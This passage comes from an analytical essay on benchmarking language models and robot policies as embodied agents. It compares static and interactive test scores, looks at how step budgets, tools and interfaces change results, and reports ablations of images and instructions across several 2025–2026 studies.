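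Retries also help less when failures have a common cause. In *Embodied Playground* (2026), a benchmark of long robot tasks, GPT-6 Astra passed 13.8% of the time on its first attempt and 19.9% within two. Two independent attempts with the same chance of success would have passed 1 − (1 − 0.138)² = 25.7% of the time. These are attempts at whole tasks, but failures can also share a cause within an episode. A model that misjudges the position of a handle will probably misjudge it again. The 79% is therefore an illustration of how much recovery can matter, and probably an optimistic one.

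### The expert's states and the agent's own

A static test on recorded frames is also easier than the real task in a way that the p^T formula does not capture. The frames come from someone who did everything right up to that point, but an agent working on its own may reach the cupboard with the sponge still in its gripper, the tap running, or the mug somewhere no recording showed.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell made this precise for imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's actions, in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose that the policy makes a mistake with probability ε per step when it is tested on the expert's states, and that each bad step costs at most 1. In a test on the expert's recorded states, it makes Tε mistakes on average over T steps. When the policy acts for itself, one early mistake can take it into unfamiliar states where every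 later step goes wrong. The probability of at least one mistake is at most Tε, and the damage is at most T, so:

extra cost when acting ≤ T · Tε = T²ε

With ε = 0.01 and T = 20, the average is 0.2 mistakes per episode on the recorded test, while the bound for the acting policy is 4. Doubling the task length doubles the mistakes on the recorded test and quadruples the bound.

This bound is a worst case. A policy that recovers quickly will do much better, and many household mistakes do little harm. The result also concerns policies trained to imitate, whereas a language model may have learned from text how to recover from mistakes such as holding a sponge in the wrong hand. Even so, a model tested on an expert's states fairly clearly gets easier questions than it would in the states its own actions lead to, and the gap tends to grow with the length of the task.

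### What the model may do, and what comes back

Interactive scores also depend on choices that have little to do with the task, such as how much work each action does for the model. According to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the earlier study CaP-X compared different levels of action and found that models depended heavily on the tools and interfaces designers supplied.

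Zhou and colleagues gave eight models access to more than 100 tools for perception, memory, reasoning and control. Average success rose by 31 points on EB-ALFRED and 36 on EB-Navigation, but by only 7 on EB-Manipulation. The small model Qwen3-8B went from 20% to 72% on EB-ALFRED, well above GPT-4o's 48% without tools. A score achieved with tools reflects both the model and its tools, so it should not be credited entirely to the model.

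The form of the action affects the success rate even when the model gets no extra skills. Cai and colleagues tested three ways for GPT-6 Astra to control the two arms in RoboDojo. It succeeded 15.6% of the time when it gave a target position for the gripper, 18.1% when it gave a direction and distance, and 9.7% when it set the joint angles itself. Cai and colleagues suggest that joint angles are too far from the terms in which the model reasons.

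The interface also includes feedback from the simulator. On the 50 basic tasks of EB-ALFRED, removing these messages lowered success by 10 percentage points for GPT-4o and 8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These drops are only five and four tasks, respectively, but a drop is expected because an image often does not show why an action failed. Removing the worked examples from the prompt had a larger effect, lowering success from 64% for GPT-4o and 72% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to around 40%.

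The RoboDojo experiments also come close to directly comparing open and closed loop. Cai and colleagues combined GPT-6 Astra with π0.5, a vision-language-action model they had trained on RoboDojo.

| Set-up | Success rate | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% | none |
| Astra sets subgoals, π0.5 carries them out unsupervised | 5.8% | 0.4 |
| Astra alone, one action at a time | 15.6% | 2.6 |
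| Astra reviews every action that π0.5 proposes | 23.6% | 7.7 |
| Astra reviews π0.5's actions four at a time | 25.8% | 2.8 |
| Astra reviews π0.5's actions and has notes from demonstrations | 54.2% | 19.3 |

In the second set-up, a much more capable model gives the instructions, but the result is no better than π0.5 working alone. Results improved when Astra could check each proposed movement and change or reject it. Reviewing four actions at a time scored slightly higher than reviewing each one and cost about a third as much. When Astra worked alone, always committing to four actions lowered its success from 15.6% to 11.4%, while letting it choose how many to commit to, from one to four, raised it to 20.0%. This supports EmbodiedBench's decision to let the model choose the length of its plan.

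All six rows use the same benchmark and the standard step limit. GPT-6 Astra's RoboDojo score could be 6% or 54% depending on the set-up, so a score quoted without the set-up is hard to interpret.

Even the general software around the model can matter. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra on 456 robot tests in two coding-agent programs, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, with the same time limits. The model solved 34% in Codex and 22% in Claude Code. Claude Opus 5.5 hardly changed (26% and 25%), so Codex isn't simply the better program. For Gemini 4 Argon, part of the difference may come from an accidental stopping rule. When Google's content filter blocked a reply, Google's program ended the session, and those attempts passed only 5% of the time. Claude Code prompted the model to continue, and those attempts passed about as often as the others.

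### The step budget

Cai and colleagues also measured how much the step limit reduces a model's performance. They ran GPT-6 Astra on twelve benchmarks, covering table-top arms, humanoids, robot hands, household work and navigation, and changed the usual protocol in two ways.

One change gave the model the demonstrations that other robot policies train on. Before testing, Astra studied the demonstrations for each task (ten for most RoboDojo tasks) and wrote itself a "knowledge package". Astra chose what to include, but the packages were much alike, with written advice, example motions, reference images, small programs, and ways to check that a step had worked and recover when it had not. The team then froze the package. Every test episode started in a fresh session with the same package, so nothing the model learned in one episode carried over to the next. The model's weights never changed.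 This setup was meant to give Astra the same information that a trained policy gets, without letting it practise on the test.

On four tasks from SIMPLE, a humanoid benchmark, the packages raised success from 71% to 91% within the standard step limit. They helped less on tasks unlike those in the demonstrations. RoboDojo has eight tasks with no demonstrations of their own, so Astra had to use a package from other tasks. Even with extra steps, these tasks had the lowest success rate of the benchmark's five groups. Zhang and colleagues had found that a single demonstration lowered Astra's RoboDojo score, so how a model receives demonstrations seems to matter a good deal.

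The other change was to allow up to ten times the normal number of steps. When the standard limit ran out, the team recorded the result and let the same episode continue, with any spills or dropped parts left in place. A success within the standard limit still counted, so the extended score could not be lower than the standard one.

With extra time, Astra's success rate on RoboDojo rose from 27.6% to 81.9% over 210 episodes, so it completed about three-quarters of the episodes it had not originally finished in time. On Bench2Dex, a set of two-handed tasks for robot hands with fingers, its success rate rose from 25.6% to 61.5%. Without the extra time, it had roughly matched the best published policy on Bench2Dex, which scored 25.5%. The gain on a long-distance navigation benchmark was small.

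The individual RoboDojo tasks fit the simple model of retries quite well. Precise tasks as a group improved most, from 15% to 87.5%, because a gripper that misses by a few millimetres can usually try again. Astra filled the tube rack in all five attempts. Zhang and colleagues had never seen it succeed at this task, but this time it had demonstrations as well as more steps. Pouring liquid into a cup stayed at 60%. In one failed episode, the cup tipped over early. Astra set it upright and went on pouring, but the spilled liquid was lost, and most of the remaining budget went unused.

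Recovery usually required a different approach. In a glasses-folding task, Astra switched to grasping from the side, tested its grip with a small lift, and finished after the standard limit had passed. In a jigsaw task, it treated the four pieces as already forming the rectangle, detected that the episode had not ended, and kept nudging them until they came apart again.

The extended limit improved success but made episodes longer and more expensive. An average RoboDojo episode took 12.5 million tokens and 55 minutes under the standard limit, and 38.6 million tokens and 217 minutes under the extended one. At the team's estimate of about a dollar per million tokens, that is roughly $12 and $39 an episode. Much of the money went on episodes that failed anyway. Astra failed all five attempts to put away a laptop and a pair of headphones, and those attempts averaged nearly 19 hours each.

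Astra's higher score, 81.9%, is arguably the better measure of its ability, because the standard step limits suit policies that move quickly and smoothly, and they cut off an agent that is still making progress. But the published scores for other systems all come from the standard limit, and the trained policies in this study were not given ten times as many steps. Those policies might gain little from the extra steps if they cannot tell when they have failed, but this is untested. The 81.9% is therefore good evidence of what Astra can eventually do, but it is a poor basis for judging how far ahead of other systems Astra is.

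The 27.6% comes from the run in which Astra was told it had the longer budget, so it had less reason to finish quickly. This probably did not lower the score much. On four other benchmarks where the team's separate run with the standard budget gave a different score, that score was slightly lower.

Neither budget counts the model's thinking time. RoboDojo's standard limits allow between 8 and 76 seconds of motion, and Astra took an average of 55 minutes to produce it while the simulator was paused. A physical robot's surroundings can't be paused, and in the team's real-robot trials, extra time had a downside. Cai and colleagues propose benchmarks in which the clock keeps running while the model thinks, and note that Vals Robobench already does this. The drawback is that the score would depend partly on the hardware and on how busy the model provider's servers were that day.

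## Static and interactive scores compared

The claim that static benchmarks overstate ability can mean that a model's static score is higher than its success rate as an agent, that the best planner in static tests is not the best agent, or that static tests measure something other than what an agent needs. A study can support one of these claims and contradict another.

Static and interactive scores can rank the same models differently, as a small calculation shows. Suppose model A chooses the right action 95% of the time, model B 93% of the time, and a task takes 20 steps. If neither model can recover from a mistake, A finishes 36% of its tasks and B finishes 23%. Both rates are far below the single-step scores, but A is still ahead. Now suppose B can repair four out of five of its mistakes, while A can repair none. B's success rate rises to 75% and A's stays at 36%. B now ranks higher because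 it can recover from mistakes, which the single-step test doesn't measure.

If models rank differently on static and interactive tests, that is evidence that the tests measure different abilities. Lower scores on the interactive test alone are not, since errors accumulate over a long task anyway. The tests could also measure different abilities even if the ranking stays the same, because models that plan well may usually recover well from errors too.

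Few studies run both kinds of test. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026), a survey of 160 benchmarks, counts 113 that score success in closed loop, 43 that score predictions on fixed inputs, and only 4 that connect the two.

### The same tasks, planned and acted out

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison of score levels. It uses 50 tasks written in plain language, such as stacking blocks, delivering packages and assigning hospital beds. A hidden formal description of each task determines whether an action is allowed and whether the goal has been met. Ten of the tasks are impossible, to test whether a model can detect this.

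In the offline version, the model receives the full description and writes a complete plan, which a formal validator checks. In the online version, the model uses tools. Some only return information, such as the rules or the current state, and one carries out an action. If the action's preconditions don't hold, the episode ends in failure.

The table gives the share of the 40 solvable tasks that each model solved. ReAct, the basic online agent, writes brief reasoning before each tool call.

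| Model | Offline, direct answer | Offline, reasoning first | Online, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 62.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 22.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.5% | 27.5% | 7.5% |

Every model did worse online, so the offline scores overstated the level of performance here. The most quoted pair of numbers, 77.5% against 40%, compares the best offline prompt with the best agent. Measured from the direct prompt instead, GPT-4o's drop is 17.5 points, less than half as large. ReAct also reasons before it acts, so it's arguable which offline prompt is the fair comparison.

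The four models rank in the same order with direct answers and with ReAct. When they reason before answering, the bottom two swap places, but only two tasks separate them in that column.

### Why an agent should never do worse

This result is odd, because an agent that can act has every option that an offline planner has. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove this as their Proposition 3.5. For every offline planner, there is an online agent that does at least as well on every task, as long as the agent can look up everything the planner was given and has enough tool calls to look it up, carry out the plan and submit. The proof constructs the agent:

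1. The agent makes four information calls, which return the task overview, the objects, the catalogue of actions and the current state. Together they contain everything in the offline planner's description.
2. It runs the offline planner internally on that description, so it gets the same plan.
3. It carries out the plan one action at a time, without checking anything, and submits.

The environment starts in the same state as the offline validator and follows the same fixed rules, so an action works online exactly when it works in the validator. If the plan is valid, the agent succeeds by following it. If the plan is invalid, the offline planner scores zero, so the agent can't score lower. If the planner answers that the task is impossible, the agent submits that answer and is right whenever the planner is.

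A task whose shortest plan has eleven steps, such as the mug task, would have a budget of 33 calls. The copying agent would need 16 of them (four to look things up, eleven to act and one to submit). An agent that also checked the state before every action would need 27, so the budget is large enough for both.

The proposition shows that a good online agent exists, but not that any particular agent is good. It also holds only if the plan and the environment follow the same rules. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) reports a case in which they don't. One of the methods it compares, NL2HLTL2PLAN, produced plans that succeeded in its own grid version of a household scene, but none of them ran successfully in the AI2-THOR simulator. An agent that copied those plans step by step would also have failed, because the grid did not follow the simulator's rules.

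### Why the agents did worse anyway

Only 7.3% of the agents' actions followed a check of the current state, although their instructions advised them to check when unsure. Episodes averaged 5.8 actions and 0.5 checks. About two-thirds of the episodes on solvable tasks ended with an action whose preconditions weren't met, which a check would have revealed.

That can't be the whole explanation, since the offline planner never checks anything either. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues put more weight on the way the agents work. They start acting without having thought the whole task through, and they seldom check whether their picture of the state is right. An offline planner can revise step 3 after thinking about step 9, but an agent that has already carried out step 3 is stuck with the result. This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. Its three agent designs don't include the one from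 the proof, which plans everything first. Running that design would have shown how much of the gap comes from committing early.

The other two designs add self-correction to ReAct, and neither helped. In one, a second call to the same model reviewed each proposed action before it ran. Invalid actions ended 66% of the solvable episodes, compared with 67% without the reviewer. Another 15% of episodes ran out of calls because each rejected proposal used one. The reviewer had the same history as the agent and no way to check the state itself.

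On the impossible tasks there was no gap to explain. The models recognised 9% of them offline and 8% online.

The study has some important limits:

- The four models date from the GPT-4o generation, and none was trained for long reasoning. Corrêa and colleagues' tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro on much larger formal tasks suggest that the offline scores are out of date. Whether the gap has also closed is an open question.
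- The tasks are symbolic. Nothing is hidden, nothing slips, and there are no images.
- One invalid action ends the episode. In EmbodiedBench, a forgotten sponge costs the agent two extra actions, whereas here it would cost the whole task. The team chose this rule to represent unsafe actions, and they accept that a rule that only reported the error would favour agents.
- Each configuration ran once on 40 solvable tasks. The 95% intervals for the two headline scores are 65–90% and 25–55%, so the drop is real but its size is uncertain.

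With more forgiving rules, the effect of feedback reverses. In *VLCP* (2026), a vision-language model writes the code that controls a robot arm. The robot succeeded on 35.1% of tasks when the model rewrote its code during the episode, but almost never when the model wrote the code only once, at the start. *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (2025) reports a smaller effect. With a fixed plan, GPT-4.1 mini reached the goal in 62% of easy cube-moving trials. Three ways of replanning during the task raised this to between 72% and 88%, and a fourth lowered it to 58%. All these plans ran in an environment, so neither study compares a static score with an interactive one. They do show that feedback during a task can greatly improve success when mistakes can be repaired.

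### Answering questions and finishing tasks

The claim about ability needs a model that does well on one kind of test and badly on the other. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied-BenchForge*, seem to have found several. They used AI agents to build the benchmarks and then gave 11 models, and people, three kinds of test:

- Offline questions about images and recordings from household robots, drones, cars and other machines, scored from 0 to 100.
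- 220 household tasks in AI2-THOR, with up to 150 steps each and a program that checks the final state.
- Questions, after each of those tasks, about what had happened in the model's own episode.

| | Offline questions | Questions about its own episode | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85.9 | 74.1% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.7 | 73.6% | 83.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.6 | 70.0% | 77.7% |
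| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0 | 59.5% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.0 | 53.6% | 20.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.5 | 42.3% | 16.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 34.7 | 55.9% | 5.0% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 55.9% of the questions about its own episodes correctly but finished only 5% of the tasks. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as a gap between understanding what happened and being able to act. The 51-point difference does not measure how much the question score overstates the model's ability.

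The main problem is guessing. Jiang and colleagues don't give a chance level for these questions, or say what form the answers take. If they were all yes-or-no questions, a model that understood nothing would score about 50%, against 25% with four options. The usual correction rescales the score so that guessing counts as zero:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (100 − chance)

Corrected for guessing, Haiku's score of 55.9% falls to 12% if chance is 50%, or to 41% if chance is 25%. Another model also answered 55.9% of its questions correctly but completed no tasks, which is a reason to doubt the 41% figure. However, a third model scored only 22.7%, so either some of the questions aren't yes-or-no or that model often gave unusable answers.

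The sample is probably small too. All the accuracies are multiples of 1/220, which suggests one scored question per episode, although the paper's two worked examples have fifteen questions each. With 220 yes-or-no questions, random guessing would reach 55.9% about one time in twenty.

Even with a known chance level, the two percentages would not be directly comparable. A question needs one correct judgement, while a task needs a long run of correct actions, so guessing finishes almost no tasks. GPT-5.5's episodes averaged 40 steps. If every step had to succeed and no mistake could be repaired, a 5% success rate over 40 steps would require a per-step success rate of 92.8%, and GPT-5.5's 83% would require 99.5%. A large difference in finished tasks may therefore reflect a fairly modest difference per step. Human performance also differs between the two tests, since people finished nearly all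 the tasks but answered only 74% of the questions correctly. GPT-5.5 is level with people on the questions and 14 points behind them on the tasks.

The level of a model's score on the offline questions means little by itself, because the questions and the interactive tasks are hard in different ways. GPT-5.5 scored 57.7 on the questions but finished 83.2% of its tasks, while Haiku scored higher on the questions than on the tasks. These results don't establish a general rule that static tests understate strong models and overstate weak ones.

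Comparing results within each model is a better test of whether the abilities differ. Jiang and colleagues also report how often a model both finished its task and answered correctly, which was 61.4% for GPT-5.5. Assuming every episode had the same number of questions, GPT-5.5 correctly answered 74% of the questions about tasks it had finished and 73% of those about tasks it had failed. The same calculation gives 71% and 67% for Claude Opus 4.7, and 59% and 61% for Gemini 3 Flash. Whether a model could answer questions about an episode was therefore almost unrelated to whether it had completed the task. Either the questions measure a different ability or they are too noisy to measure much. Either way, they are a poor basis for predicting how well a model will act.

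The six models in the table rank in the same order on the offline questions as on tasks finished. But the questions about a model's own episode put Haiku above Claude Sonnet 4.6, which finished three times as many tasks as Haiku. This may be partly because each model gets different questions, depending on what it did in its episode.

### Where the rankings agree

Other studies also find that static tests rank models well. *VRBench* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a static test for robot arms that scores a whole motion, not just a list of steps. The model receives three images of a simulated kitchen, the robot's starting position and an instruction. It then writes out the motion as 36 gripper positions and orientations, with the points at which the gripper opens or closes. Without running a physics simulation, a program checks geometrically whether each grasp and release happens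 in the right region and order, whether the arm could follow the path, and whether it would hit anything.

An unfinished stage blocks the stages that depend on it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to put a large bowl in a cabinet and stack a smaller one on it. It placed the large bowl correctly, but its grasp of the small one was just outside the accepted region. The grasp scored 98.87 out of 100 for closeness, and the stacking scored zero.

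Chen and colleagues then ran six of the models on the same 50 tasks in simulation. Each model monitored the robot and gave instructions, while the vision-language-action model π0.5 controlled all the robot's movements.

| Planner | Static score (0–100) | Success in simulation | Tasks solved, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6 | 58% | 29 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.8 | 54% | 27 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46.3 | 44% | 22 |
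| Qwen3.8-Max | 34.6 | 36% | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.3 | 32% | 16 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.5 | 28% | 14 |
| None (π0.5 with the instruction only) | – | 42% | 21 |

The static test and the simulation produce identical rankings, so the rank correlation is 1.00. The ordinary correlation, which measures how close the points come to a straight line, is 0.93. This is an excellent result for a static test. The static test was also faster, taking 1.7 minutes per task compared with 16.8 for the simulation in a comparison on 20 of the tasks.

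The two rankings match exactly, but they cover only six models. Two unrelated rankings of six would match only once in 720 tries on average, so the agreement is unlikely to be chance. A rerun could easily swap two of the bottom three models, though, because they are two tasks apart from each other and, with 50 tasks, each success rate has a standard error of about seven percentage points. The models also range very widely in ability, from GPT-6 Luna to GPT-6 Astra, and almost any reasonable test can tell those two apart.

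Chen and colleagues scored nine models statically, but the top scorer, Claude Fable 5.2, was not among the six they ran in simulation. Fable led Astra by only 1.1 points because its motions were easier for the arm to follow and caused fewer collisions, while Astra was better at choosing the right places and the right order. Fable would have been the most useful model to add, because π0.5 makes the motions in the simulation, so Fable's advantage might not have helped it there and Astra could well have ranked higher.

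The agreement is also much weaker for individual tasks. When one model solved a task and another failed it, the successful model had the higher static score 62% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The shared executor, π0.5, explains much of this. It solved 21 tasks without a planner, more than it solved with Qwen, DeepSeek or Luna, so the simulated scores of those three partly measure how rarely the planner hinders the executor. Luna's static plan for moving an onion into a pan earned 0.61 points, but the transfer succeeded because π0.5 could do it unaided. Conversely, Astra's plan for putting a piece of cake in a mixer bowl earned 99.61 points, but in simulation the cake slipped out of the gripper and landed beside the bowl.

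*SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found similar agreement with more models. Ten models attempted 870 simulated household tasks by calling skills that one shared program carried out. In the static test, the models had to predict the next call at 2,387 moments from recordings of real robots. Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that both tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was 0.87, so the two tests agreed on about 42 of the 45 pairs. The scores themselves were far apart. Qwen3.8-27B predicted 48% of the next calls correctly but finished only 18.5% of the tasks.

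Pointing accuracy in still frames, a narrower static test, was a weaker predictor of task completion. The ten models pointed at the right object between 70% and 88% of the time, but even the best, GPT-6 Astra, finished only 42.1% of the tasks when it could name its targets instead of pointing at them, against 95.4% for people. Three models built for robotics pointed at least as accurately as two general models of similar size, but finished at most 1.2 percentage points more of the tasks when these required pointing. Better pointing did not fix other problems the models shared, such as stopping too early.

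### When a static test should predict well

The static test should cover the same kind of situation as the interactive one. Gupta, Konan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVQA*, collected 1,000 multiple-choice questions in five areas, including robotics, web browsing and games. They compared how these questions ranked 12 models with how SpatialWorld, an interactive benchmark, ranked the same models. The questions on spatial planning, the closest match, gave a rank correlation of 0.895 with SpatialWorld's physical tasks, and questions from the other areas gave lower correlations. General tests of charts, university subjects and science had rank correlations of only 0.44 to 0.67 even with AgentVQA.

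Static scores are also more reliable when the world stays as the test assumed, but a person in the room usually changes it. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, studied household robots that use trained predictors, not language models, to learn someone's routine and help without being asked. Earlier studies tested such robots on fixed recordings or against simulated people who never adapted to them. When Patel and Chernova had a language model play a user who adapts to what the robot does, the best earlier methods did far worse, and some made more work for the user than they saved. Tests on recordings could not detect this, because the people in them do not react to the robot.

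A static score should rank models well if they differ widely in ability, the test gives them the information they would have when acting, and the same software carries out every model's decisions. It will probably rank them badly if they are close in ability, if they differ in how well they recover from errors, or if their actions change what happens next. These studies do not support reading a static score as a success rate, even when the ranking is perfect.

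Static and interactive tests can give similar results because the interactive test requires little interaction. ALFWorld is a text version of household tasks that researchers often use to train and test agents. In *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026), an agent called GiGPO-7B still solved 74.6% of unfamiliar games when every observation was empty. Agents can get much of what they need from the list of actions that the game offers at each turn. Such a score is weak evidence that the agent can look at a room and respond to it, even though the test is interactive.

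When Wei and colleagues replaced every image with a black one, no model finished more than 7.4% of the tasks, although GPT-6 Astra still carried out 41.5% of the actions in the reference solutions. The model could work out much of the procedure from the instruction alone, but it needed the images to find out which dishes were dirty or which tap was running.

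## Testing spatial grounding

Spatial grounding means connecting words and plans to the right objects, places and distances in a scene. An agent may correctly plan to put a dirty mug in the sink but pick up the jar beside the mug, stop half a metre short of the counter, or fail to account for the sponge it is already holding. Spatial grounding combines four skills, and most interactive tasks need several at once.

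| Skill | In the mug task | How failure appears in an interactive test |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the object | Telling the mug from the jar, and a dirty mug from a clean one | The agent picks up the jar, or stores a dirty mug |
| Judging distance and direction | Working out how far away the mug is, and on which side | The gripper closes on air, or the agent stops short |
| Knowing the body's own position | Knowing that the hand is full, or that the hip is against the counter | The agent keeps walking into the counter |
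| Choosing a useful viewpoint | Moving round the kettle to see what is behind it | The mug never enters the frame |

Still images can test whether a model finds objects and, to some extent, whether it judges distances, because an annotator can mark the right answer. Choosing a viewpoint and keeping track of its own body depend on the agent's movements. In a recorded frame, someone else has already chosen the viewpoint, and the model has no body to track. An interactive test can involve all four skills, but a single success rate does not show which one failed.

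### Removing or changing one input

An ablation runs the same episodes twice, once as normal and once with one input removed or changed:

effect of an input = success rate with it − success rate without it

The black-image test described earlier removed the agents' visual input. Its large effect means that the agents needed the images under those conditions, but not that they used them well. A model that falls from 23% to 4% depends on vision, but it fails most of the time even with the images.

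A small effect is harder to interpret. The agent may be ignoring the input, or it may be getting the same information from another input, such as an error message that the drawer is shut. The success rate may also have already been too low to fall much.

Changing an input is often more informative than removing it. A robot given no instruction is in a situation it never encountered in training, which may cause part of any drop in performance. If the experimenter instead swaps two mugs and the robot reaches for where the right one used to be, it has probably learned a location rather than what the instruction means.

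### Household tasks without images

AsgardBench, which Microsoft released in March 2026, is designed to make images matter. Its 108 tasks vary which dishes are dirty, where things are and what is in the sink, so the same instruction can require different actions. After each action, the agent learns only whether the action succeeded. Tupini and colleagues tested models with images, with text alone, and in some cases with text plus messages explaining each failure.

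| Model | Images, no reasons for failures | Text only, no reasons for failures | Text only, with reasons for failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 36.1% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.5% | 35.2% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.3% | 25.0% | – |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 68.8% | 21.9% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.4% | 13.9% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o | 23.4% | 4.2% | 8.6% |

Removing the images cut each of these scores by more than half. The last column shows how easily text can substitute for images. Qwen3-VL did better with full error messages and no images than with images and only success signals.

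Claude Opus 4.5 still finished 36% of AsgardBench's tasks without any visual input. The prompt lists the objects in the scene and the rules of the environment, and the action "find" puts the agent in front of any object it names. An agent that washed every dish would pass some tasks without knowing which dishes were dirty, if it had enough steps. AsgardBench mostly tests whether a model recognises the state of objects and knows what it is holding. It doesn't test searching or judging distance, because "find" removes the need for both.

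AI2-THOR shows a held object floating at the bottom of the frame, so a salt shaker in the hand looks much like one on the table. Tupini and colleagues therefore drew a translucent hand over the image. Removing the hand cut GLM-4.6V's success rate from 30.6% to 15.7% and Kimi-K2.5's from 68.8% to 61.4%, but barely changed GPT-4o's. Other mistakes came from misreading the scene. GPT-4o, for instance, mistook reflections for flames and concluded that the stove was on.

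In Yang and colleagues' EmbodiedBench, the effect of removing images depends on how much of the task each action completes. GPT-4o chose whole skills in the first two environments below, and small movements or gripper positions in the last two.

| Environment | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|
| EB-ALFRED (household skills) | 56.3% | 58.0% |
| EB-Habitat (household skills) | 59.0% | 56.0% |
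| EB-Navigation (small movements) | 57.7% | 17.4% |
| EB-Manipulation (gripper positions) | 28.9% | 16.2% |

GPT-4o did about as well on household tasks without images as with them, even in the part of EB-ALFRED whose instructions identify objects by their appearance (52% without images, 46% with them, on 50 tasks). The exception was the long tasks in EB-Habitat, where removing images cut success from 64% to 36%, perhaps because the images helped the agent keep track of where it had already searched. On the longest navigation tasks, success fell from 55% to zero without images. These scores are from early 2025 and newer models would do better, but the contrast between the two kinds of action should last longer because it comes mainly from the interface.

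A model can pass the mug task by relying on familiar patterns from text. The list of permitted skills names everything the agent can handle, the "find" skill replaces the search, and the rest is the usual procedure for washing a mug, which the model has met many times in text. The model needs the images only when the text leaves something open, such as which of two mugs the user means. A high score on such a task is evidence of household knowledge and an ability to respond to error messages, which are useful to a robot but are not spatial grounding.

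Yang and colleagues also examined 110 of GPT-4o's failures and attributed only 4% of those in EB-ALFRED to perception, against 33% in EB-Manipulation. They classed another 44% of the manipulation failures as planning errors, but these were mostly poor estimates of gripper position, which are spatial mistakes.

### When the scene gives the task away

An instruction can be redundant too. In a kitchen with one mug and one cupboard, a robot that has watched people put the mug away can do the same without using a word of the instruction. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, measure how far a training set allows this with a quantity they call scene entropy:

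H = −Σₛ p(s) Σₜ p(t | s) log₂ p(t | s)

- s is a starting scene, and p(s) is the share of training demonstrations that begin there.
- t is a task, and p(t | s) is the share of that scene's demonstrations that show it.

If every demonstration in a scene shows the same task, H is zero and the words add nothing. If a scene has K equally common tasks, it contributes log₂ K bits, weighted by its share of the data. RoboFollow has 75 tasks in six starting scenes. Four of the scenes have 16 tasks each, one has seven and one has four, so:

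H = (64/75) × 4 + (7/75) × 2.81 + (4/75) × 2 = 3.78 bits

That is about the same uncertainty as choosing among 14 equally likely tasks. For LIBERO, an established robot benchmark, Guo and colleagues calculate 0.88 bits, equivalent to fewer than two tasks.

They trained nine robot policies on 3,750 demonstrations. Seven were vision-language-action models, and two were world action models, which also learn to predict what will happen next in the scene. The tests had four levels. One repeated the training conditions, one kept the instruction but swapped the objects' positions, one kept the layout but recombined familiar words into new instructions, and one changed both. Guo and colleagues scored intent, meaning whether the robot went for the right thing, separately from execution, so a clumsy grasp of the right block still earned credit for intent. These are four of the policies' intent scores,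 out of 100, on instructions about spatial relations such as "to the left of":

| Policy | As in training | Objects swapped | New instruction | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.1 | 45.5 | 58.0 | 44.9 |
| ACoT-VLA | 100.0 | 8.7 | 60.9 | 48.0 |
| π0 | 98.2 | 0.0 | 4.1 | 15.7 |
| Fast-WAM | 83.1 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 41.9 |

Six of the nine policies scored zero when the objects swapped places. Guessing would sometimes succeed, so these policies were probably going consistently to where the right object had been in training.

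The models' behaviour did depend partly on the instructions. When π0.5 received an empty instruction under training conditions, its completion rate on the spatial tasks fell from 98.8% to 6.3%, or one in sixteen, which is what a robot would score by always performing the same one of sixteen tasks. π0.5 apparently used each instruction as a label for a memorised movement, which is enough for a near-perfect score as long as nothing in the room moves.

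Using a better vision-language model inside the policy did not fix this. The model inside π0.5 correctly answered 3 of 20 questions about one of the scenes, while Qwen3-VL-4B correctly answered 19. But when the objects in that scene swapped places, a policy built on Qwen scored 6.3 for intent and π0.5 scored 75.7. The comparison is confounded because the Qwen policy also scored lower under training conditions (67.9 against 93.6). Still, the Qwen policy performed poorly even though its underlying model answered questions about the scene almost perfectly.

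RoboFollow's results come from policies trained on about 50 demonstrations per task in fixed layouts. Guo and colleagues did not test whether more varied layouts in training would help, though I expect they would help a good deal. Training π0.5 on five phrasings of each instruction instead of one raised its score from 41.5 to 53.0 at the level that changed both layout and wording. In a trial on a real robot, the score fell from 50% on trained instructions to 15% on new ones, although the two sets may not have been equally hard. None of this applies directly to general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra, which did best in RoboDojo on the tasks that depended on understanding the instruction.

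### Testing each skill separately

Removing an agent's images shows that it needs to see, but not which spatial skill it lacks. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (Peng, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests skills separately in NativeEmbodied, a benchmark with 1,085 test cases in AI2-THOR. The agent has no "find" or "go to" command. It moves by giving a distance in metres and turns by giving an angle in degrees.

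Four of the tests cover one skill each. For perception, the model lists the objects in view, where they are relative to the agent and what they rest on. For alignment, the target is already close and in view, and the agent has 15 steps to turn until the centre of its view is on the target. For navigation, the target is in view across the room and the agent has to get within a metre of it. For planning, the agent can call ready-made navigation functions, so only the order of steps matters. Search, one of three harder tasks, requires the agent to find an object, approach it and centre it in its view.

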